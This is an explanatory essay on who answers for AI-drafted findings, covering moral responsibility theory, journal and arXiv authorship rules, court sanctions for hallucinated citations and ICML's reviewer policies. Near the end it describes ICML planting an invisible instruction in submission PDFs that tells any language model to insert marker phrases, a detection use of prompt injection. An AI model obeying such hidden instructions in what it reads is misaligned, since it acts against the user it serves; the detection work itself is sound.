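# Who is responsible for a finding when AI drafts the reasoning

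## What it means to answer for a claim

Large language models produce text by predicting what comes next, using patterns learned from very large collections of writing. People now use them to search for evidence, sort it, attach citations and draft the argument that leads to a conclusion. A person or institution then puts its name to the conclusion, as when a lawyer files a brief, a scientist publishes a paper or an agency sends a decision letter. Philosophers, lawyers and journal editors discuss who is responsible for such a conclusion, but they do not always mean the same thing by "responsible".

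A *finding* is a conclusion that someone presents as established by evidence and that others are meant to rely on. It consists of *claims*, which are true-or-false statements that a person can check one at a time. The *signer* is the person who puts the finding forward by signing or approving it, whether an author, lawyer, auditor, officer or official. A *reviewer* checks a machine's draft before anyone adopts it, and may also be the signer.

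### From evidence to signature

Suppose a city engineer signs a report finding that an old footbridge is safe for another five years. Someone had to collect the evidence, which included inspection reports, load tests, and a survey of rust in the steel. Someone had to map that evidence to claims, linking a statement such as "the main cables are sound" to a particular document, and cite the document so that readers can look it up. The report also needed an inference from the steel's condition today to the bridge's safety over the next five years. The engineer then had to decide whether to adopt the evidence, claims, and reasoning as her finding.

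A language model can do much of the work at every stage before that decision. With access to an archive, it can retrieve documents, match passages to claims, write the references and draft the connecting argument. *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research* (Stoyanov and Ilieva, 2026) lists literature synthesis, data analysis and formal reasoning among the tasks that scientists already hand over to language models. *Responsibility is not required for authorship* (Levy, 2024) points out that researchers also ask models for objections to an argument and then for rebuttals of those objections.

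How much judgment the engineer delegates depends on how she uses the output. Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, calls delegation "routine" when it does not affect the substance of the author's judgment and "cognitive" when the author uses the output as a basis for deciding what counts. If the engineer asks for a list of inspection reports, reads each one and searches the archive herself for others, the delegation is routine. If she assumes the list is complete, the delegation is cognitive, even though collecting documents looks like clerical work, because the output determines which evidence the finding rests on.

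O'Driscoll and McGreal (2026), in *Determining Accountability in AI-Assisted Scholarship*, explain what a person does in adopting an AI's draft by borrowing a distinction from the sociologist Erving Goffman. He divided the role of speaker into an animator who utters the words, an author who composes them and a principal whose position they express. A politician who reads out a speechwriter's text is its animator and principal but not its author in this sense. Likewise, a model can do much of the composing while the human remains the principal. Pennock (2024), in *AI and Responsible Authorship*, makes a similar point about science, where he thinks authorship is less a matter of writing the text than of authorizing it as a fair account of the evidence.

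None of this tells the principal what to do before she approves. Stoyanov and Ilieva propose a minimum condition. For a claim *g*, let *P(g)* be 1 if someone presents the claim as warranted, let *V(g)* be 1 if humans have completed the checking that a claim of that kind calls for, and let *R(g)* be the set of people who take responsibility for presenting it. Then:

$$P(g)=1 \implies V(g)=1 \ \text{and} \ R(g)\neq\varnothing$$

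They also define a quantity *O(g)*, which runs from 0 for purely human work to 1 for purely machine work, and deliberately leave it out of the condition, so a claim that came entirely from a model faces the same test as one that a person worked out by hand. Completing the check does not guarantee that the claim is true. It also does not oblige anyone to publish, since the check may show that the claim lacks support. The formula states a norm, but signers do publish claims that nobody has checked, and much of the disagreement about AI-drafted findings concerns what they owe when that happens.

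### Giving reasons and bearing consequences

Causing a false finding is different from being morally responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that he had no reason to expect. He caused the explosion, but he may not be to blame for it. So even if a model's output helped cause an error, that doesn't settle who is responsible.

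Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argues that there are three kinds of moral responsibility. Suppose the bridge report is wrong because the engineer never opened the rust survey. *Attributability* concerns judgments about her character, such as that she is careless. *Answerability* means that people can properly ask for her reasons, such as why she thought the cables were sound. *Accountability* means that she may face consequences when a claim or decision proves wrong, such as having to correct the report, take the blame or lose her licence. Shoemaker ties accountability to sanctions in a broad sense that includes expressed resentment.

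Replying to Shoemaker in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, Smith (2012) rejects the division and argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. In one of Shoemaker's examples, every anniversary George gives his wife flowers she dislikes, and she is quietly disappointed. In another, he has had several affairs, and she swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker thinks she holds George answerable in the first case and accountable in the second. Smith objects that if she lost her temper about the flowers, nothing about George or his conduct would have changed, so her reaction cannot determine which kind of responsibility he bears.

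That seems a fair objection to Shoemaker's way of drawing the line. The distinction is still useful for findings, because a journal can ask an author for her reasons without punishing her, and an employer can dismiss her without asking for them. Smith's account also implies that signers can be answerable for things they never consciously thought about, including many unintentional omissions, because what people overlook generally reflects what they take to matter. An engineer who did not think to open the survey would still have to explain why.

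*Liability* is a legal duty to bear a cost or a penalty. It can exist without moral fault, as when an employer must pay for damage an employee caused. Smith sets legal responsibility aside as a separate conception with its own conditions. Writers on authorship often conflate legal and moral responsibility. Levy, for example, takes "taking responsibility" for a paper to include standing behind its conclusions, deserving credit or blame for them, and being the person who faces legal action if the paper contains libel.

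### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person is morally responsible for what she did only if she had enough control over it and knew enough about it.

*Responsibility and Control* (1998), by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, gives the most influential account of control. It requires *guidance control*, which means that the process that produced the action must be the person's own and must respond to reasons. The person need not have been able to do otherwise. A hypnotised man lacks guidance control because, in their words, "his behavior would be the same, no matter what reasons there were". The process need not respond to every good reason, but its responses must form an intelligible pattern, so that someone who would stop for one reason would also stop for a stronger one.

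Stoyanov and Ilieva apply this to research. A scientist who hands tasks to a model keeps guidance control if she can approve, correct, repeat or reject the results for reasons. They add that putting a name on the work without such control does not meet the obligation. The test for a signer is therefore whether the engineer would have refused to sign if the draft had contained a bad argument. If she approves whatever arrives, her decision to sign does not respond to reasons. That does not necessarily excuse her, because responsibility for an outcome can derive from an earlier choice, and she may have chosen to work that way. An employee whose manager allows two minutes per draft has a much better excuse.

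The knowledge condition has more parts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), a blameworthy person must plausibly have been aware of what she was doing, its moral significance, its likely consequences and, more controversially, some alternative. In the entry's example, John, who works in a fitness centre, presses what he takes to be a light switch. It starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she breaks an arm. If John had thrown away the instruction booklet unread, or ignored a sign above the button, he would be to blame for not knowing what it did. Most philosophers think that such ignorance does not fully excuse a person.

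A signer who never opened the sources resembles John with his booklet. But Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen, among others, argue that a person is to blame for her ignorance only if it resulted from something she did earlier, knowing it was wrong. On this view, an engineer who sincerely believed that the model's citations needed no checking might not be to blame at all. Many philosophers reply that this excuses too many people who plainly deserve blame, and they ask what the person could reasonably have been expected to foresee.

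### Why most writers think software cannot answer

The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises scholarly journals, bars AI tools from authorship because they cannot take responsibility for the work. Most people who write on the subject agree that current software cannot answer for a claim, but their reasons differ and do not all support the same conclusion.

Sanctions can take away an engineer's licence, income and reputation, but a model has none of these, and if a company withdraws or retrains it, the company bears the loss. Answering for a claim also involves a lasting commitment. Stoyanov and Ilieva expect the responsible person to remain ready to explain, defend, reconsider or withdraw a claim whenever someone challenges it, perhaps years later. Companies replace models, a new session may have no record of the one that produced the draft, and nobody treats a model's past answers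 as binding on it.

Mirończuk gives a different kind of reason: a model cannot understand, justify or defend claims, and so lacks the basis for taking responsibility for them. This reflects an older idea about people. R. Jay Wallace argued that it is reasonable to hold people accountable only if they are at least candidates for exchanging moral criticism and justification.

Sanctions bear on accountability, while understanding bears on answerability. A system with a permanent memory and money that a court could seize would partly address the worries about sanctions and commitment, but would do nothing to address Mirończuk's.

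On Smith's account, what an agent answers for must reflect the agent's own evaluative judgments, so it is not enough that a model can give reasons when asked, even though they are often good ones. But psychologists such as Jonathan Haidt have argued that people also often make up their justifications after the fact. Smith answers that quick human reactions can still embody judgments. Whether anything in a language model counts as a judgment is disputed, and that question is probably decisive for anyone who accepts her view.

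Moritz Schlick proposed a different theory of responsibility in 1930, in which the responsible party is whoever reward and punishment can usefully influence. Developers do train models with numerical rewards, so a follower of Schlick would have to decide whether such a reward counts as a motive. Critics object that theories of this kind leave out the attitude towards the wrongdoer that blame involves. Pennock says only that AI agents are "not yet" able to take responsibility. Levy accepts that they cannot take responsibility, but disputes that scientific authorship requires it.

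Scholarly usage mostly follows the majority view. *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?* (Poudyal, 2026) examined 366 titles and abstracts on generative AI in higher education. AI was the most frequently named actor, with 2,050 mentions, but no sentence made it responsible for anything, and the only sentence that explicitly linked AI with accountability said AI was not accountable. This is evidence of how one field writes its abstracts and does not show that the field is right.

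### Four ways a machine-drafted finding goes wrong

The errors that a signer may have to answer for differ in how hard they are to catch. The bridge report could contain any of these:

- *Fabricated citation*, a reference to a source that does not exist. The draft cites a 2021 rust survey that nobody carried out.
- *Unsupported citation*, a reference to a real source that does not bear out the claim. The draft cites the 2019 survey for the soundness of all the cables, but the surveyors examined only the northern ones.
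- *Omitted contrary evidence*. The draft leaves out a 2023 inspection report that describes a cracked weld.
- *Faulty inference*, a conclusion that does not follow from what the sources establish. The draft projects the survey's average rate of rusting five years ahead, although the yearly figures in the survey show the rate climbing.

A clerk or a simple program can check the archive's catalogue and find within a minute that the 2021 survey does not exist. The 2019 survey does exist, so somebody has to open it to learn which cables the surveyors examined. The cracked weld is harder to catch, because a reviewer could read every cited document and still miss it. She has to search the archive afresh and read what turns up. Some faulty inferences are visible in the draft itself, when the conclusion plainly does not follow from the stated premises. In this case, though, the arithmetic is correct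 and the mistake shows only in the yearly figures. A reviewer who has not read the sources can therefore reject some bad arguments but cannot confirm that an argument is sound.

Confirming that every item in a reference list exists is the easiest check, but it catches only the crudest error and reveals little about any others. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, does the most damage in checks that require the reviewer to read the sources.

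### Four views of who must answer

On one view, whoever signs a finding answers for everything in it, however it was drafted. On another, a person can answer for a claim only if they understand it well enough to justify and defend it, a capacity that Mirończuk calls authorial warrant. A third view is that responsibility should follow control, so it belongs to whoever could have changed the result. Its supporters worry about responsibility gaps, where nobody meets the conditions for answering, and moral crumple zones, where a person takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. Others hold that no human needs to understand a claim once a machine has checked every step of it, as a program can check a mathematical proof written in code.

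## The view that whoever signs answers for everything

On the strictest view, whoever signs a text is responsible for all of it, however it was produced. An engineer who signs a bridge report that cites an invented 2021 survey is responsible for that claim whether she made the survey up, copied the reference from a colleague or let a model write the paragraph. Explaining how the error got in may persuade people to go easier on her, but she is still responsible for the claim.

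Scholarly publishers and courts both hold versions of this view. They agree fairly closely on what a signer answers for, but differ much more on how to punish a signer who failed to check. Much of the dispute over the rule is about punishment.

### What authors take on

The Committee on Publication Ethics holds human authors fully responsible for their manuscript, including any part a tool produced. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, sets four conditions for authorship. An author must have contributed substantially to the work, drafted the text or revised it critically, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work.

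The ICMJE's explanation of the last condition softens it. Each author agrees to make sure that any question about the accuracy or integrity of any part of the work is investigated and resolved, and should be able to say which co-authors are responsible for the other parts. So if a reader challenges the tissue samples in a cancer study, the statistician has to make sure the challenge is properly answered, but the wording doesn't require her to have examined the samples herself.

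ArXiv, a repository where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, holds each author individually and fully responsible for everything in a paper. UKSG (2023), an association of librarians and publishers, reported that when arXiv adopted this policy in 2023, it also ruled out listing a program as an author, partly because a program cannot agree to arXiv's terms and conditions.

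In May 2026 arXiv introduced a penalty for authors who don't check a model's output. Dietterich (2026), who chairs its computer science section, announced it in a series of posts on X. If a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that its authors did not check, he wrote, "we can't trust anything in the paper". ArXiv then bans the authors for a year, and afterwards their submissions "must first be accepted at a reputable peer-reviewed venue". His examples of such evidence were fabricated citations and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an offer to change a 200-word summary or an instruction to replace a table's illustrative figures with real ones.

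One offence is enough to incur the penalty. In an account carried by Slashdot, Dietterich says that a moderator documents the problem, the section's chair must confirm it before arXiv imposes the penalty, and the authors can appeal. It is less clear how long the peer-review condition lasts. Ars Technica (2026) took it to be permanent, while 4gravitons (2026), a physicist's blog, read it as a probation covering the next few papers. Dietterich's posts give no end date, and Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, points out that Dietterich announced the policy in a thread, not on a formal page of arXiv's site. People defend the strict rule largely for its clarity, so this uncertainty is a real defect, though easy to fix.

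Authors are responsible for far more than arXiv punishes. Dietterich's list of their responsibilities includes biased content, plagiarism and mistakes, but a ban requires proof in the text that nobody checked it. The invented survey in the bridge report would justify a ban. The survey of only the northern cables, the missing inspection report and the bad projection would not, because an author who had read every page could still have made those errors. The Next Web gives a practical reason for this limit. Programs that try to recognise machine-written prose are unreliable, and a wider ban could punish people who had used AI responsibly.

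### What a lawyer's signature certifies

For American lawyers this rule is law. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every filing. Whoever presents the filing certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, applied Rule 11 to a lawyer who had cited a case invented by ChatGPT. The court held that lawyers must at least read the authorities they rely on, and thereby confirm that those authorities exist and are valid. It referred the lawyer for possible discipline.

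A duty to read requires more than a duty to verify a list of references. A lawyer who opens each case will find out which ones are fake and will usually also notice when a real one does not support the argument.

In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in the federal court in Manhattan, a lawyer left even the checking to software. National Law Review (2026) reports that in June 2025 the defendant's lawyer filed a brief full of false citations in support of a motion to dismiss. Judge Katherine Polk Failla ordered him to show why she should not sanction him. His response looked AI-generated and contained another false citation, and she warned him that new technology did not excuse him from verifying his cases. While that matter was still pending, he filed a proposed reply brief that cited another nonexistent case.

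At a hearing in August, he admitted under oath that he had relied on AI. He said he had found cases through an internet search and then put the brief through three rounds of AI review. He had never checked the citations himself. Of the 60 cases in the brief, 14 did not exist, and some of the others came with misattributed quotations. Looking up the cases in a legal database would have exposed the fakes, and he admitted he could have used one through a bar library.

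Because Failla had raised the question of sanctions herself, she could impose them only if she found that he had acted in bad faith, which requires more than carelessness. It was enough that he was aware of a high probability that his way of using AI would produce false citations and went ahead without finding out, even if he did not know they were fake. Lawyers call this conscious avoidance. She held that he had broken Rule 11 by submitting cases he had not read, even if she believed everything he told her. She added that she does not oppose the use of AI in legal research and writing.

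In February 2026 Failla struck out the defendant's filings and entered a default judgment, so the company lost without a ruling on the merits. She weighed the defence lawyer's bad faith, the harm to the other side, the pattern of conduct, whether he had corrected it and whether he was likely to repeat it. The pattern mattered most, because he had carried on after explicit warnings. In October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 for the work of the opposing lawyer who had uncovered the fake cases. The opposing lawyer had asked for $43,086.59, but Failla cut the fees by a tenth, mainly because the defence lawyer practises alone and has limited means.

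Fake citations do not always lead to such serious consequences. Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) describes *Dec v. Mullin*, in which a lawyer cited two nonexistent cases and a false quotation before the federal appeals court in Chicago. The lawyer denied having used AI, and later wrote to the court that the citations came from another brief, which could no longer be found. If that is true, the lawyer may never have used a chatbot, but that makes no difference under the strict rule. The judges admonished the lawyer and imposed no other penalty. The errors were unintentional, the lawyer was contrite, and the fake cases supported a legal standard that nobody disputed.

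*LiveVideo*, another New York case, raised the question of who counts as the signer. A lawyer had let other people use his login for the court's electronic filing system, and they filed papers that he had not written, reviewed or authorised. According to National Law Review, one brief with his typed signature still contained a line presenting "a revised and more coherent version of the text". The magistrate judge took the leftover line as evidence that the lawyer had abandoned a duty no lawyer can delegate. His failure to read the papers was itself the misconduct, so it could hardly excuse him. The filings continued after a $10,000 penalty, and in June 2026 the trial judge awarded the defendants $85,056 in fees and costs. He based the award on a statute against needlessly multiplying litigation and on the court's inherent power, rather than on Rule 11.

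A Delaware ruling of November 2026 held a signer responsible for errors without fining him. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a magistrate judge found three lawyers in breach of the rules of professional conduct over AI-generated authorities in a brief, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third was local counsel, a lawyer who practises in the district and files there for colleagues from elsewhere. He said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors, and either fact might explain the leniency.

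English law imposes much the same duty. In *Ayinde* (2025) the High Court considered two cases together. In one, a barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a housing claim against a London council. In the other, a solicitor had submitted 45 citations, 18 of them to nonexistent cases, after relying on research his client had done with AI tools. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research, or rely on someone else's AI research, must check the results against authoritative sources. It compared this to a lawyer's responsibility for a trainee's work. It referred the lawyers to their regulators and chose not to start contempt proceedings.

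The courts held every lawyer in these cases answerable for the false citations, whoever or whatever had produced them, but the consequences depended on how honest the lawyer had been and how often it had happened. *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?* (Grove, 2026) mentions two more lawyers, who lost the right to practise before a major US appeals court for six months after repeatedly filing fake citations. ArXiv, by contrast, has announced one penalty for everybody, including first offenders who are sorry.

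### The case for the rule

An editor or judge can apply the strict rule without knowing how a text was written. If signers answered only for the sentences they had written themselves, somebody would have to establish which sentences came from the model, what the signer had asked it for and whether a colleague had edited the result, and would often have to rely on the word of the people with most to lose. In *Dec* the lawyer's explanation relied on a brief that nobody could find, but the court could admonish the lawyer without tracing it.

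The rule also places the duty on the last person who can stop an error before others rely on it. The signer has the finished draft and can hold it back while she checks the sources. The judges in *Dec* said that legal databases have made it easier than ever to verify a brief's citations. For scientists, Tay lists several programs, many of them free, that compare a reference list with bibliographic databases, though a match shows only that a source exists.

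Another argument for this view is that it discourages people from blaming the tool. *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, objects to the suggestion that fake references need not affect a paper's validity. The post argues that machine learning researchers mostly know that models make up references, so those who leave no time for checking evidently do not make accuracy a priority. If their field tolerates this, they will keep trying to see how much responsibility they can shift onto a model. The argument is strongest against experts. An author who sincerely believed that her software had verified its references has a better excuse, but that belief gets harder to hold with each publicised case.

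Dietterich's reason for the ban is more contentious. He holds that one piece of unchecked output makes the whole paper untrustworthy. David Sanders, a biologist at Purdue University who investigates research misconduct, told Grove that he agrees, because checking references is easy and authors who don't bother with it can't be relied on to scrutinise their data. Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College, compared a fabricated citation to driving three miles an hour over the speed limit. He thinks such references are too obviously wrong to damage the literature, and that citing a real work for something it does not say is much worse.

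Miller is right about which error misleads readers more. But Sanders is using the fake reference as evidence about the authors, and even a crude error can be informative about them. How informative it is depends on the case. A leftover instruction to insert real numbers casts doubt directly on the data. A single invented reference in the introduction shows that nobody looked it up, but it is weaker evidence about an experiment that another member of the team may have run carefully. "We can't trust anything" therefore overstates the evidence. It is easier to defend as advice to readers of an unreviewed paper, who have only the authors' care to rely on.

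### When the penalty falls on someone else

The company in *Flycatcher* lost by default judgment, although it did not write the brief and the judge's finding of bad faith was about its lawyer. Rule 11 forbids courts to fine a client for its lawyer's unsupported legal arguments, which suggests that the drafters saw the problem. A default judgment is not formally a fine, but it can cost the client much more.

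American courts generally hold clients responsible for what their lawyers do. In *Link v. Wabash Railroad* (1962), the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit because of a lawyer's neglect, reasoning that the client had freely chosen the lawyer and could not escape the consequences of the lawyer's conduct. A client with a bad lawyer can sue for malpractice. The effect on the opponent also matters. In *Flycatcher*, the opponent had spent time and money exposing invented cases and would have had to keep doing so.

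These are reasons for letting a lawyer's acts bind the client, but they do not show that the client did anything to answer for. A malpractice claim may also be worth little against a lawyer who cannot afford his opponent's full fees. The strict rule makes the signer answerable, and the lawyer signed, so it does not require the default judgment. The fee award against him personally fits the rule much better.

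Co-authors are in a different position because they did sign the text. Vitomir Kovanovic, a professor at Adelaide University writing in ScienceAlert, thinks it reasonable to expect every author to vouch for the whole paper when there are only two or three. But some papers have hundreds of authors, who each work on their own specialty and trust the others to do the same, and he thinks it harsh to ban them all for one person's bad reference. Wilkins (2026), in *Academics in Meltdown Now That They’re Responsible for AI Hallucinations*, quotes Miller asking about a citation in a language that one author cannot read, or on technical material that only a colleague understands.

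Miller's example is weak against the ban as Dietterich described it, because an author who reads no Japanese can still find out whether a Japanese paper exists, and the ban tests only for existence. The example is much stronger against the principle behind the ban, that each author takes full responsibility for all the contents, because nobody can vouch for what a paper says if she can't read it. The ICMJE's wording handles this problem better, since it lets her name the colleague who can and requires her to follow up when someone raises a doubt.

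Supporters of the strict rule can answer that nobody has to sign. A researcher who joins a paper gets credit for all of it and can ask her co-authors how they checked the references before she agrees. Some researchers accept this responsibility. Kyunghyun Cho, a prominent AI researcher at New York University, publicly apologised when fabricated references turned up in a paper he had co-authored, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing*. Still, a group that divides its checking sensibly may include one careless member, and a year's ban would harm the others far more than having to apologise.

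The reply also assumes that every listed author agreed to be listed. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich asked Dietterich what would happen if somebody put his name on an AI-generated paper and uploaded it without telling him. Another user proposed that arXiv ask co-authors to confirm their authorship. That seems nearly essential if a name on a paper is to count as a signature. Unlike an author listed without his knowledge, the lawyer in *LiveVideo* had at least handed over his login.

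ArXiv does distinguish between co-authors in some cases. Since October 2026 it has limited each author to two submissions a month, and it counts a joint paper only against the person who uploads it (The Insider, 2026). The cap exists to protect moderators' time, so arXiv can treat the ban differently without contradicting itself. But it could give the uploader, or whoever admits to having added the reference, a heavier penalty than the other co-authors.

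### Whether anyone can enforce it

Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, welcomed arXiv's policy but doubted that it could work. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), he pointed to an estimate that authors will post thousands of manuscripts with fabricated citations on arXiv every year. Staff would have to judge each case and handle appeals. If they pursue only a few cases, the risk of a ban may be too small to deter anyone.

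The workload has since grown. ArXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and nearly 9,000 support requests came with the surge. Gault (2026) reports that the volunteer moderators are struggling to keep up. Even with the new cap in force, about 42,000 papers arrived in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). These figures make Richardson's worry about staff time more pressing, though they don't show whether authors now check their references more carefully.

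Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin defends the ban, arguing that research has many rules but few ways to enforce them. She sees its main target as paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of ready-made articles, and notes that legitimate authors can appeal. Achal Agrawal, who founded the group India Research Watch, told Grove that as long as institutions reward quantity, punishments are needed to limit misconduct, even if they are sometimes unfair.

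Agrawal's concession matters more than he may have intended. The deterrent to a careless author is roughly the chance of a ban multiplied by the harm it would do. If arXiv cannot raise the chance, it has to rely on the harm, which means severely punishing the few people it catches to deter the many it doesn't.

Another worry is who those few will be. One critic told Dietterich that arXiv would go easier on well-known researchers at rich institutions. Dietterich agreed that there could be bias, both among moderators and in arXiv's standard detection program, and he invited researchers to study it. The ban itself rests on evidence that anyone can see in the text, but arXiv uses unreliable software to help choose which papers to examine closely. In reply to a similar complaint, 4gravitons says that nobody is likely to trigger the ban by accident unless they paste directly from a model. That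 is reassuring about innocent authors, but a careless postdoc could still be caught when an equally careless well-known researcher is not.

Fake citations are easier to catch in court, because each brief has an opponent with a reason to attack it. The *Dec* judges also criticised opposing counsel, though more mildly, for failing to spot the fake cases, and Failla awarded a lawyer fees for spotting fake cases. A reader who finds an invented reference in an arXiv paper can file a complaint but gets nothing for doing so.

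arXiv could automate some of the enforcement. 4gravitons wonders why arXiv lets authors type references as free text when it could link nearly every citation to a real paper and return an error if the link fails. Kovanovic suggests that AI systems check each reference list and pass suspicious entries to a person. Either measure would treat the professor and the postdoc alike and stop most fabricated citations before anyone read them. But it would also remove arXiv's best evidence that authors have not read their own paper. Careless authors would still submit papers, but their reference lists would look correct, so moderators would have to open the sources to catch them.

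## The view that answering for a claim requires understanding it

Some writers hold that people can answer for a claim only if they understand the grounds for it, and that a signature without this understanding is responsibility in name only. Mathematicians similarly expect anyone who publishes a proof to understand it. Suppose a councillor asks the engineer why she thinks the footbridge's main cables are sound. If she never opened the rust survey, she can only say that she found the sentence in the draft. Under the strict rule she is still responsible, and she may lose her licence over the claim, but the councillor has learned nothing about the cables.

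Editors of several statistics journals hold a similar view. *Generative AI in Publishing* (Yan, Glickman and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel at which the editors disagreed about whether authors may take ideas or proofs from a model. They agreed more on what to ask authors: whether they understood the work, had verified it, had made an identifiable contribution of their own and could answer for every claim.

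### Warrant for each claim

Mirończuk uses the term "authorial warrant" for the ability to understand, justify and defend a claim. An author can have warrant for some claims in a paper and not others. The engineer may be able to defend the load-test figures, because she ran the tests, but not a claim about rust. Mirończuk thinks warrant is necessary for taking responsibility, but he doesn't offer it as a complete account of responsibility. An author who fully understands her paper can still refuse to correct it.

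His practical test is whether she can reconstruct the reasoning from the evidence to the claim without offering the model's output as a sufficient reason. An engineer would pass if she could explain what the surveyors measured and why the cables are strong enough despite that much rust. She would fail if she replied only that the model found no problem in the archive, even if the cables are fine.

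An author can pass without having been able to do the work unaided. A biologist who could not have written the analysis code can have warrant for its results if she can explain the procedure and has tested it on data with known answers. The right check depends on the task. For edited prose, an author compares the two versions to see whether the meaning has shifted, and for a citation, she opens the source. Mirończuk singles out the framing of the research question, because a model that supplies the question also influences what the author will later count as relevant evidence.

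Mirończuk's example of a model-made pool of references shows why he applies the test to claims rather than tools. As with the engineer's list of inspection reports, the delegation is routine or cognitive depending on whether the author relies on the pool to determine which sources count, and one pool can involve both. Suppose a model finds 40 trials of a drug and the author reads them all. She can rely on her own reading to write that three large trials found a benefit, but if she writes that no trial has found serious harm, she is also relying on the model not to have missed one. Mirończuk allows cognitive delegation, but she would have to search the trial registers before she could defend the claim about harm.

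"Reconstruct" could also mean retracing how the work came about, which is often impossible. An audience member at the statistics panel had consulted many models in about a hundred exchanges and could no longer say which had contributed what. Paul Albert, who co-edits *Statistics in Medicine*, advised reporting that broad pattern honestly instead of trying to recover every prompt. This seems right for most purposes, since an argument can be good even if nobody remembers who thought of it. But Mark Glickman, who moderated, pointed out that trying several models and choosing among the outputs can affect the statistical inference. If an author runs twenty analyses and keeps the most striking, a reader needs to know about the other nineteen to judge it. In such cases the history is part of the justification, so an author who no longer knows it can't fully justify the finding.

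People can also overestimate how much they understand, because following a fluent explanation feels much like being able to give it. Understanding may also fade, which matters if somebody challenges the claim years later. Mirończuk cites a randomised study by Barcaui in which undergraduates with unrestricted access to ChatGPT did worse on a test 45 days later than those who had studied in traditional ways. These students were learning new material, so the result is only weak evidence about experienced signers. Mirończuk suggests questioning contributors live, without help from a model, about their evidence, assumptions and methods. He acknowledges that nobody has yet shown this to be effective or fair.

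### What a yes-or-no check leaves out

Under Stoyanov and Ilieva's condition, a claim *g* can be presented as warranted (*P(g)* = 1) only if humans have finished checking it (*V(g)* = 1) and at least one person is in *R(g)*, the set of those who take responsibility for it. A model can't belong to *R(g)*, because they define it as a set of humans.

They work through three claims that a model has generated, and the bridge report can supply an instance of each:

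- The engineer checks the claim that the bridge passed its last load test, and the records support it. *V* is 1 and she may present the claim, which puts her in *R*. She may also leave it out.
- She checks the claim that all the main cables are sound and discovers that the surveyors examined only the northern ones. *V* is again 1, because she has completed the check, but she can't present the claim in that form. A narrower claim about the northern cables would need its own check.
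- She checks the five-year projection and finds that the evidence is mixed. *V* is 1 here too. She may report the projection if she states the uncertainty and accepts responsibility for it.

*V* = 1 can hold whether a claim is well supported, doubtful or unsupported. The condition rules out cases where a researcher submits a convincing section whose citations, calculations or central inferences she has not examined. Stoyanov and Ilieva object that a researcher who does this passes part of her own checking on to the peer reviewers.

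A yes-or-no *V* also doesn't show how good the check was. Someone has to decide what counts as checking a claim, and a lax journal and a demanding one would both record a 1. Even good checks leave some risk of error, which grows with the number of claims. If a report makes 50 claims and each still has a 2% chance of being wrong after checking, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, assuming the errors are independent. *V* is 1 throughout. Stoyanov and Ilieva suggest that later work could measure the depth and reliability of verification alongside *V*. There is a case for keeping the binary version as well, since with a score, people would be tempted to submit work they had only partly checked.

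A more serious omission is that the formula does not specify who did the checking. It could be satisfied even if an assistant completed the verification and the only member of *R(g)* was a director who had read nothing. Stoyanov and Ilieva's text is stricter, since it says that anyone who takes responsibility must understand the essential chain of evidence and inference. The director would fail that requirement, but the formula does not include it.

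### Judgments that nobody owns

Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, calls a case like the director's an *unowned judgment*, which is an evaluation, claim or decision that a model has shaped and that no accountable person or institution is prepared to stand behind. Ye's main example is peer review. One reviewer forms her own opinion of a paper and has a model improve the wording. Another submits a model's objections without being able to tell whether they are correct. If an editor asked whether they had used AI, both would have to say yes, so the answer would not help the editor decide which review to trust.

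In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) set rules on reviewers' use of language models. ICML reported that about half of the respondents to its survey would, as authors, require reviewers to work without the models, and about half would allow some use. It therefore adopted two policies. Policy A banned the use of language models in reviewing. Under Policy B, reviewers could use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to identify strengths and weaknesses, suggest key points, outline the review or write it.

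To catch violations, the organisers put an instruction, invisible to human readers, in the PDF of every submission. It told any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. The organisers picked each pair at random from a list of 170,000 phrases, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by chance. A person then inspected every match. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports 795 offending reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had all agreed to Policy A. Authors have to nominate a reviewer for each submission in return for the reviews it receives, and 398 of the 506 held that role. ICML rejected the 497 papers tied to those 398 reviewers, about 2% of all submissions.

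Ye objects that detecting a model's involvement reveals little about which judgments the reviewer delegated or whether she could defend them. The organisers say they are not judging the quality of the reviews or anyone's intentions, only that the reviewers broke a rule they had accepted. That is a good reason for a penalty, but it concerns whether reviewers kept a promise, not whether they could defend their judgments. A reviewer under Policy A who worked out every objection herself and had a model tidy her English broke the rule but owned all her judgments. A reviewer under Policy B who asked a model for weaknesses, tested each against the paper and kept the two she agreed with also broke the rule, but by Ye's standard she owned her judgments too. A reviewer could also follow Policy B fully, misunderstand the model's explanation of the paper, and recommend rejection on grounds she couldn't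 defend.

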